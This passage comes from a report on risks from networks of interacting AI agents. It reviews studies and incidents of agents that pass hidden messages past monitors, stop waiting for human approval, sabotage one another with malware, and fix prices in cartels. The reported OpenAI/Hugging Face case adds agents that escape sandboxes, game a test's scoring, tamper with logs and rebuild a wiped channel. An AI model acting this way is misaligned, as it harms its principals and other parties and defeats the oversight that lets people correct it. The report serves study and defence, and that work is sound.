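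Weckbecker and colleagues argue that this influence can get past both filters and rewording, since the messages do not mention the target and need no exact phrase. However, they did not test a filter, and a monitor might notice agents that keep praising a number. The harm was also very small. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on reading messages, because in its simulations of 18 to 42 agents, many changes of belief did not show in what the agents wrote.

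### Making agents less alike

Running agents on several different models limits how many of them a single bad update can reach. If all 10,000 freight agents run on one model, the update affects all of them. If they are split equally among four models, it affects 2,500, but with four developers issuing updates, bad updates happen about four times as often. The average loss stays the same, but losses on the worst days are smaller if the models do not share the fault.

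The drawback is that someone has to test and maintain four systems, some of which may be less accurate. A single firm has little reason to do this, because it benefits from choosing the best model, while the added correlation between failures mostly affects others.

Giving agents different roles is easier than giving them different models. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents running on one model roles such as sceptic and domain expert. The correlation between the agents fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Making the agents' answers more random had a similar effect but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while mixing two models brought the correlation down to 0.40. These results come from small models answering questions with two possible answers. A role would probably not help an agent whose model misreads dates.

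Begin and colleagues also suggest that markets track the effective number of independent agents, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), shown in the last column of the table above. Calculating it requires records of past errors. Tieman and Markou's compression method needs only samples of text, but it predicts shared errors weakly. Either method may require companies that treat their choice of model as a trade secret to disclose it or provide samples of their agents' work.

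A checker from a different model family is less likely to share the worker's blind spots. Anderson recommends choosing monitors this way, and says developers usually use a different model from the one being monitored, but less often one from a different family. Kim, Garg and colleagues provide some evidence for this. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct.

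Suppose a checker answers each question itself and approves the worker's answer if the two match. Of the questions the worker gets wrong, the checker also gets half wrong. If its wrong answer matches the worker's 60% of the time, it approves 30% of the worker's errors. If there were three equally likely wrong answers and the checker's choice were independent of the worker's, it would approve about 17%.

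An outside checker has drawbacks too. A second company may see private data, and a checker weaker than the worker rejects good answers that it could not have produced itself. The same study found that models underrated those more accurate than themselves. A firm that uses the best available model may therefore have to choose between a similar checker that misses the errors both models make and a weaker one that rejects good work.

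### Slowing or stopping a fault

A network can also reduce R. The table starts from the example where p is 0.1, each agent makes four handovers a day, and repair takes five days.

| Change | R | Expected total cases from one |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | Can reach much of the network |
| Agents may make only two handovers a day | 1 | No fixed limit in the simple formula |
| Agents may make only one handover a day | 0.5 | 2 |
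| Agents wait three days before re-delegating | 0.8 | 5 |
| Someone repairs the agent after two days | 0.8 | 5 |
| A warning cuts p to 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Rate limits would also have helped with the job queue, where they could have held each agent to one request a second instead of 30. But they slow legitimate work, especially for the busiest agents. The limit has to apply to all of a principal's agents combined, because a company could otherwise avoid it by running more agents.

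Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on how to share a resource. This might prevent a flood of requests without the need for a fixed limit, but Anthropic says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. A false claim posted there could also quickly reach every agent.

A cooling-off period before re-delegation helps only if someone can find the fault during the wait. In the example, a three-day wait leaves an affected agent only two days to pass on tasks before its repair. But if people discover the error only when trucks arrive on the wrong day, the wait also delays the discovery, which removes much of the benefit. The wait also adds three days to every handover without the fault.

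A circuit breaker pauses part of the network when failures or requests pass a set level. With 10,000 independent agents and 100 expected failures a day, a threshold of 200 would almost never cause a false alarm, but it would pause work early on a day heading for 1,090 failures. Stock exchanges use a similar rule to pause trading, and US regulators extended it to individual shares after the 2010 flash crash. If the agents belonged to different companies, someone would have to collect failure reports from all of them. The breaker would also miss errors that nobody notices, such as a wrong tariff code that customs accepts.

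Neither Anthropic nor Papadopoulos and colleagues tested rate limits, waiting periods or circuit breakers in these experiments, so the argument for them here rests on arithmetic and experience with other systems. The short warning has direct experimental support. A circuit breaker can also do harm, because it stops healthy agents as well as faulty ones. It would hold up a pallet of medicine along with the garden lamps unless the operator had decided beforehand which shipments could continue.

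## How groups of agents fight or coordinate without permission

Rate limits and circuit breakers contain faults, but a group of agents can do harm even when none of them is faulty. Two freight agents that each try to get the best deal for their own firm can leave both firms worse off. Agents that are supposed to work separately can also find one another and work together on something nobody asked for.

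### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Either rule works if every driver follows it. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

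Conflict happens when agents have partly different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Examples include wars, lawsuits and overfishing. In a benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

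Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as price fixing. It also matters for safety because many plans for controlling AI systems rely on one model to watch another. Motwani and colleagues found that in 26% of attempts, GPT-4 could pass a hidden message to another model without an equally capable monitor noticing.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which come from the agents' incentives and could get worse as the agents become more capable.

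### When every agent serves its own user

A group of agents can produce a bad result even if each agent does what its own user wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows mathematically why. In a delegation game, each principal has exactly one agent, only the agents act, and the result for each principal depends on what all the agents do. The paper uses four measures, each from 0 to 1, to describe the agents.

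| Measure | What it captures | A value of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | The preferences are identical |
| Individual capability | How well an agent pursues its preferences, given what the others do | It always makes its best available choice |
| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to one another | All the agents want the same outcome |
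| Collective capability | How far the agents get beyond what selfish play would give them | They reach the highest average payoff available |

Suppose two firms each need a truck on a busy Friday. Each firm's agent can book one truck, or reserve three and cancel all but the cheapest at the last minute. If both agents book one, each firm saves €300 compared with shipping a week later. If only one agent reserves three, its firm saves €400 and the other firm finds no truck. If both reserve three, prices jump and each firm saves €100. The table lists firm 1's saving first.

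| | Agent 2 books one | Agent 2 reserves three |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 books one | €300, €300 | €0, €400 |
| Agent 1 reserves three | €400, €0 | €100, €100 |

Agent 1 does better by reserving three trucks whether agent 2 books one (€400 instead of €300) or reserves three (€100 instead of €0). The same holds for agent 2, so both reserve three and each firm saves €100, although each would have saved €300 if both had booked one truck. Neither agent has made a mistake or disobeyed its firm, so individual capability and individual alignment are both 1, and the loss comes from the agents' failure to cooperate.

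Sourbut and colleagues measure such a loss as a share of the gap between every principal getting its best possible payoff and every principal getting its worst. Here those payoffs are €400 and €0, so the loss of €200 is 50% of the gap. They prove that the loss can come arbitrarily close to 100% even with perfect individual alignment and capability. If the four payoffs in the example were €400, €399, €1 and €0, the loss would be 99.5%.

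Their main theorem puts an upper limit on the principals' average loss:

loss ≤ M + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + R

M is the loss from agents whose preferences differ from their principals', and CC is collective capability. The best available average payoff is w*, and w₀ is the average payoff in the worst outcome of selfish play without mistakes. If the agents make mistakes, w₀ falls to w_ε. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R is a remainder. In the truck example, M, CC and R are 0, r is 1, w* is €300, and w₀ and w_ε are both €100, so the limit is €200, which is what each firm loses. If the agents could agree to book one truck each and keep the agreement, CC would be 1 and the loss would disappear.

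Collective alignment affects how good the best available outcome can be. The two firms cannot both save €400, because each saves that much only when the other finds no truck. In the version of the measure that Sourbut and colleagues use in their experiments, collective alignment in this game is only about 0.11. But higher collective alignment does not guarantee a good result by itself, since Sourbut and colleagues also construct games in which it approaches 1 and nearly everything is still lost.

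A further condition is called calibration. Suppose only one truck is left, and a delay would cost firm 1 €10,000 and firm 2 €100. Each agent scores a delay to its own firm as a loss of 10 points. Both agents are perfectly aligned, since each wants exactly what its firm wants. But even if they cooperate perfectly to lose as few points as possible, they have no reason to give the truck to firm 1 rather than firm 2.

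To guarantee the best results, the principals therefore need all four measures to be high and the agents' scores to reflect what is at stake. A group can do well without this, by luck or because the situation is forgiving. In simulations with random games of about ten outcomes, the principals' average payoff rose with each of the four measures, and alignment mattered more than capability. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that alignment mattered more because coordination is easy in small games. Real delegation is also more complicated than the model, since one firm may run many agents and people can intervene.

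Language models fall into traps of this kind. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the truck example, and let them communicate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should cooperate with a near copy of itself, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Anthropic's agents did make the same choice, but they chose to stop cooperating.

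### Agents that would each wait for approval

People can also lose the ability to stop an agent when agents work together. An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. In an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. An agent that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to wait, because the person will probably stop a harmful action.

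*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends this model to two agents. In its example, each agent controls one of a firm's two advertising campaigns and can launch it without asking, wait for the marketing manager's decision, or scrap it. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, but is very uncertain about both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of a shared budget and the second gets 60%. The manager knows the true profits and usually, but not always, picks the better option. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1 first.

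| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own, because if the other campaign is scrapped, it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But if both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Once both have launched, neither gains by going back to waiting, and the manager has no say over either campaign. Each agent launches because waiting might let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

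This result occurs only because the manager makes mistakes. If the manager always chose the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than launching. The example is also a borderline case, because with these settings an agent acting alone waits only if it expects its campaign to earn between −0.5 and 0.5, and the example uses 0.48.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that any number of agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together if the values of their actions simply add up. They call this case "knife-edge" because small departures from it can break the result. Suppose running both campaigns is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If an agent expects 0.4 from its own campaign and knows the other will launch, it expects to add 0.55, so it launches without asking. An agent that expects only 0.1 would still wait. The danger is therefore greatest with agents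 that were already close to acting without permission.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues gives a higher-stakes example in which two countries use AI systems to respond to cyberattacks. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. Both outcomes are stable, so the result depends on what each system predicts the other will do. A system that expects the other to act without approval will do the same. Both examples are mathematical and don't measure how often real agents ignore an off switch for such reasons.

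### Organisations with worse ethics than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives experimental evidence that groups can lose a property their members have. The team, mostly from Anthropic, gave the same tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", groups of agents with different roles and a common goal. In ten tasks, a simulated consultancy advised a client, such as a bank that wanted higher profits from lending. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. In two more tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

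The organisations did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the ethics score rated from 1 to 7 how well a proposal followed principles drawn from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. When both ran on Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations. Some of the difference arose because single agents refused more tasks, and refusals received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. For a plan to increase painkiller sales, single agents scored 5.16 and organisations 3.42.

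Splitting up the work seems to be part of the cause. An agent that handles only costs may never consider whether the whole plan is legal, much as a delegator may fail to pass on a price limit. When some agents objected and refused to contribute, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the agent writing the final proposal heard mainly from those that had agreed to help. Simple forms of review did not solve the problem.

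Language models graded the consulting proposals, but people who rated 74 of them without knowing which system wrote each one found the same kind of gap, though their ratings agreed only moderately with the model grades (a correlation of 0.57). In the two software tasks, a program measured the results, but the researchers had designed the tasks so that better business results required worse ethical ones. A team would therefore look less ethical just by being better at pursuing the stated goal. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model shows the gap, and the newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.5, which several later models have replaced.

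Criminals can exploit the same weakness. Anderson describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks for other Claude agents, and Anthropic's monitoring did not detect that the tasks were parts of an attack.

### Three agents and one program

The organisations that Shen and colleagues studied had a common goal. Anthropic also tested agents whose goals were incompatible. It gave three copies of a model shared access to a Python program and told each to convert it to a different language. At first, no agent knew that the others existed. The agents had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model.

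All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and turned to sabotage. They locked one another out, shut down one another's work and installed malware, sometimes disguised as another agent's software. One agent running on Mythos Preview noted that cutting off the others would be "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would make the system unusable.

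The models differed mainly in how the fight ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic defined as all the agents agreeing to a resolution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force, which Anthropic defined as one agent shutting the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised, removed their hostile software and asked for a human to intervene.

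The 98% figure covers only the end of each run. Behaviour did not improve steadily with capability, because Mythos-class models often succeeded in locking out the other agents before making peace. A more capable agent can also use force faster. In a real company, an hour of sabotage could destroy work or stop a service, even if the agents apologised afterwards.

A truce between agents also may not give their principals what they want. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. This ended the fight, but the agents had chosen between their users' instructions themselves. A person in charge might have preferred another language for reasons other than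 speed.

Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in real use inspired the experiment, but does not say how often such fights occur. The experiment gave the agents contradictory orders and enough access to damage one another's work, so a company could prevent much of this fighting by giving one agent sole control of the program.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills, when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it apart from the others, but the agents communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

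The most detailed outside account of the OpenAI/Hugging Face hacking incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary of their report by the Argentine university UNDEF, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

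Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They then worked together for days to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents later rebuilt it.

Some agents seem to have been influenced by what others did. Anderson cites recorded reasoning that OpenAI's researchers presented in August, in which an agent gives "peers doing it" as a reason to continue the attack. But an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted agents that were misbehaving anyway. Wijk and colleagues, however, describe an agent that judged another agent's activity to be malicious and refused to take part.

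According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training the models to work as subagents was an important reason they deferred to other agents. If so, the agents may have treated messages from unfamiliar agents much as they would treat an orchestrator's instructions. Testing this explanation would require comparing the models with similar ones that had not received the training.

The incident is limited evidence about ordinary use because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring systems and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It is also unclear how much safety training the models had received. A company's freight agents would normally have tighter limits and little reason to attack a website. But the sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents apart whatever the models tried to do. They failed, and other tests or products that depend on such separation could fail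 too.

Anthropic's models have also coordinated without permission. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 agents in its security tests had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. One agent had also pressured a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project to accept harmful code. Anderson considers this case less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. The case suggests that the problem extends beyond one company's models, although Anthropic may train its subagents in a similar way.

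Anderson goes further and argues that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents. An agent with a modest aim can often succeed alone, while one with a large aim has more reason to recruit help. Shutdown attempts would also leave the most persistent groups in place. The Hugging Face incident only partly fits this argument. The agents looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, but the group kept to the narrow aim of doing well on its test.

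### Testing groups

Developers mostly test models one at a time. Anderson, writing in August 2026, found only two exceptions in system cards, the documents developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. One was a set of basic tests in Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing simulated businesses. Testing single models would have missed the gap that Shen and colleagues found, because it appeared only when they compared a single agent with an organisation on the same task.

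Sourbut and colleagues explain that a good test observes agents both alone and in a group, because how well they cooperate can't be inferred from how well they perform alone, nor each agent's abilities from the group's behavior. A developer could therefore run the same model alone, with copies of itself and with other companies' models, and check whether it still stays within its limits and stops when told to. Some tests should include conflicting instructions, and others should check whether agents that ought to be separate make contact.

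No developer can test every combination of models, because twenty models can form 15,504 different teams of five, before counting different roles. Group tests can show that a failure is possible, but a pass is weak evidence of how groups with a very different make-up will behave. Testing also carries risks, since the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

Investigations after an incident can reveal problems that the tests missed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish whether model instances colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices.

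### Changing how agents learn to treat one another

If training made the agents too deferential, different training might make them less so, but agents that ignore one another too readily may fight. Anderson points out that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic thinks training on business tasks also contributed. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8.

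Rewarding agents for their share of a group's success has drawbacks too, because they may exaggerate their contributions or hide their methods from one another. Another option is to have a second model watch for bad behaviour during training and penalise it. But if that behaviour still helps an agent succeed, the agent may learn to hide it or even collude with the second model.

The turf war suggests a more precise aim for training than general trust or distrust of other agents. An agent that finds its work reversed should consider that another agent may have received different instructions, and ask a person before retaliating. Mythos 5 often took these steps, but usually after the sabotage. Training agents to take them earlier could prevent much of the damage without making them obey strangers.

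However, a developer can train only its own models, and a user can still instruct a well-trained agent to act selfishly. These limits matter most in open networks, where agents from many companies interact.

### Designing the place where agents meet

Anthropic argues that shared environments need redesigning because better models alone will not be enough. People cooperate partly because they have reputations to protect and courts to appeal to, while agents mostly have neither. A well-designed environment can make cooperation worthwhile even for an agent that serves only its own user's interests.

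In the truck example, carriers could charge a fee for reserving several trucks and cancelling the extras. Reserving three trucks gains an agent €100 more than booking one, whatever the other agent does. A €150 fee would turn that gain into a €50 loss. Both agents would then book one truck, and each firm would save €300. The fee requires no change to the agents and no trust between them, but carriers would need to recognise when several reservations come from the same firm, which is difficult if agents can hide whom they work for.

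One possible fix in the advertising example is to give each campaign its own budget and keep it from affecting the other's sales. The value of running both would then be the sum of their separate values, and by the theorem of Agrawal and colleagues, both agents would wait for the manager. Full separation is often impractical because real campaigns compete for the same customers, so Agrawal and colleagues also suggest rewarding agents for coordinating on waiting and penalizing each agent for the harm it causes the others.

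For agents that share a program, the equivalent would be a record of who is working on what, a rule that only one agent can change a given part at a time, and a person who settles conflicting instructions. A company can set this up today for its own agents. When the agents belong to different companies, someone has to run the shared system, and the other participants have to trust that operator.

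Redesigning the environment looks like the most useful of the three remedies for conflicts of interest, because it can work on agents that nobody involved has trained or tested. It is less reliable against agents that look for ways around the design, as the agents in ExploitGym did. Separation also needs active monitoring in such cases, and OpenAI had turned that monitoring off for the ExploitGym test.

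## What trading between agents could do to markets

When an agent can choose among several delegatees and pay the one it picks, delegation becomes a market. In the shipment example, agent A could advertise the job, brokers' agents could bid for it, and A could bargain with the cheapest bidders before paying one of them. The winning broker's agent could then buy customs work the same way.

### What agents could save

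Finding a partner and settling the terms are part of the cost of any deal. Suppose brokers' quotes for the pallet are spread evenly between €700 and €900. The cheapest of n quotes then averages 700 + 200/(n + 1) euros, which is €750 for three quotes and about €710 for twenty. An owner who spends ten minutes on each call would probably stop at three, because seventeen more would take nearly three hours and save about €40. An agent could ask all twenty at little cost.

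Agents can also ask about things that no website lists. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) argues that easy communication between agents would let buyers and sellers explore special requests that now require a phone call. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of two travellers whose agents want the same hotel room. One agent gives up the room in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user values more. People rarely make such small deals today because arranging them takes more effort than the deals are worth.

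Buyers get these savings only if sellers compete and the buyers' agents choose well. Experiments give reasons to doubt both.

### Undercutting and price fixing

Economists often start from the Bertrand model, in which sellers with the same costs offer identical goods and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose each seller pays 10 for an item and all of them charge 15. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 takes every customer, so another cuts to 14.98. Even with only two sellers, the undercutting continues until the price reaches 10, where a further cut would mean a loss.

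The result can change when the same sellers meet repeatedly, because a price cut today may start a price war tomorrow. Let π be the sellers' combined profit per round at a high price, n the number of sellers, and δ the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. A seller that keeps the high price earns π/n every round, which is worth π/[n(1 − δ)] in total. If it undercuts the others slightly, it earns almost π once and nothing after they retaliate. Keeping the high price is therefore at least as profitable when

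δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Fast software makes it easier to reach. If rivals respond to a price cut within a minute, the seller that made the cut has the whole market for only that minute, and it has almost no reason to value the next minute less than the current one.

Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

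The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers in the Bertrand model also charge the same price when competition works. A shared price well above 10 would settle the question, but Anthropic does not report the prices, the model or the number of runs. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), found that pricing agents running on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level, and that innocent-looking changes to their instructions affected how far above that level the prices rose.

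### Cartels among vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a test from the company Andon Labs, each agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year at the same location as the others and tries to finish with as much money as possible. The agents can email, trade with and pay one another. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

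One such cartel broke down in a July 2026 round between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models competed under human pseudonyms, so each knew that its rivals were AI systems but not which ones. According to an account quoted in Reece (2026), all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

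In the Bertrand model, each machine has an incentive to undercut the others. If customers buy 300 bottles a day and the three machines share the sales equally at $2.15, each makes a profit of $65. A machine that sells all 300 at $2.14 makes $192.

Opus 5 was the least reliable partner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. At one point it identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products anyway. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi, so breaking truces did not bring Opus 5 first place. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports $11,182 for Opus 5,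 which seems to be its score in the version of the test without competitors.

Training affects how readily agents collude, but Anderson seems to overstate how much Anthropic's changes for Opus 4.8 reduced collusion. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a first-hand account, says Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models. It also made less money than they did. A company that picks its pricing agent by profit alone might therefore choose one more willing to collude.

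Collusion is more attractive in the test than it would be for a real company, because the agents' score is their bank balance and no authority fines them. The test still shows that agents can think of price fixing without a human suggesting it.

### Earlier software and competition law

The best field evidence concerns specialised pricing software, not agents running on language models. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, where such software became widely available around 2017. In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose by 28% when both adopted it, according to the 2020 version of the study, but did not change when only one did. The rise began only about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The researchers had no list of adopters and inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set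 prices, so the estimate is somewhat uncertain.

Competition law is hard to apply to such cases because it targets agreements. The Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" between companies. A seller that watches its rivals' public prices and independently decides to match them generally breaks neither law.

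In 2015, US prosecutors charged a seller of posters on Amazon who had agreed on prices with competitors and used software to carry out the agreement. The case was legally simple because people had made the agreement. Agents that email each other price floors would leave similar evidence of an agreement, although a court would have to decide whether it binds their companies. Agents that match prices through a public board may leave none.

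A European ruling suggests how courts might treat a company that did not know what its agent was doing. In *VM Remonts* (2016), an outside contractor had used one food supplier's bid for a public contract to work out the bids of two rivals. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be liable for an independent contractor's collusion if, for example, it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. Now that published tests show agents fixing prices, a company that tells its agent only to maximise profit may find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen collusion. A court might not treat an AI agent like a contractor, though, and the agent's conduct would still have to involve collusion in the legal sense.

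Authorities could test pricing agents before companies use them, for example by letting copies of the same agent compete and checking whether prices settle near cost. They would then not need to find evidence that companies agreed to fix prices. But real markets have shortages, differing costs and loyal customers, so the right price is much harder to identify than in a game where every seller has the same cost.

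### The crash of 6 May 2010

A market can also fail without any coordination among traders, if each one reacts to what the others have just done. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. The figures below come from the September 2010 joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC.

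| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aims to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, had bought some of the contracts and now sell about 2,000 of them. They trade nearly 140,000 contracts in all, and the price falls by about 3%. |
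| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and end up with only about 200 more than before. The price falls by another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price begins to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | The disruption spreads to individual shares and funds. More than 20,000 trades take place at prices over 60% away from those of moments before, and the exchanges later cancel them. |

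The selling program treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts. Suppose 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 100,000 a minute, the program sells 9,000, even though no new buyer has arrived. The extra selling pushes the price down, other traders hurry to sell, and volume rises again.

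Tomašev and colleagues cite the crash as a case in which trading algorithms triggered a collapse. That description leaves out the person who chose to sell such a large amount without a price limit. The high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, according to a 2017 study of the trading records by Kirilenko and colleagues, but that pattern did harm in those market conditions.

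Agents running on language models could create a similar loop. Suppose 100 trucks are available for 80 shipments on a normal Friday, and each firm's agent reserves a backup truck whenever fewer than 25 are free. After 76 ordinary bookings, 24 trucks remain and the agents start reserving backups. The last few shipments are then left without a truck, although there were enough for all 80. If the agents share a model, more of them are likely to react in the same way at the same time.

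Other features of the 2010 crash apply less well to trading between AI agents. Language models take far longer to respond than high-frequency trading programs, which gives other traders more time to step in. An agent might also notice that a price makes no sense and ask its principal before selling, which a program with a fixed 9% rule could not do. But the 2010 crash took place on exchanges that could pause trading and cancel bad trades. When agents buy freight or computing power directly from one another, there may be no exchange that can do either.

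### What financial regulators have said

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that trading models could collude or learn to profit from market stress without their human managers intending it. The Bank still maintained at the time that existing rules could cover AI.

The Bank of England's position shifted in June 2026. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden called it unrealistic to rely on a human to approve every action by an agent. She warned that agents that react similarly could amplify volatility, and said the Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that the Bank is also working with Germany's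 central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study whether agents cause herding.

In November, Committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity, which is how easily traders can find someone to buy from or sell to (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says the Committee's assessment that month examined what happens when agents at different institutions interact or respond to similar information. In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, had called for tighter safeguards on AI agents.

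Trading agents are one of the Bank's concerns about AI, but apparently not the most urgent. In *Agents of change*, Breeden named cyberattacks as her most immediate concern for financial stability. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) covers the Bank's July report. The risks it describes come largely from investors, who may have paid too much for AI companies' shares or borrowed to buy them. A fall in those shares could cause a crisis even if no agents were trading.

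AI agents delegating to one another do not appear to have caused any economy-wide disruption so far. The regulators are warning about what could happen if use grows. Breeden cited a survey in which 52% of finance firms said they already used agentic AI, but she added that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks. This is somewhat reassuring for now, but it also means nobody has seen how large numbers of these agents behave in a real market panic.

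### Buying through an agent

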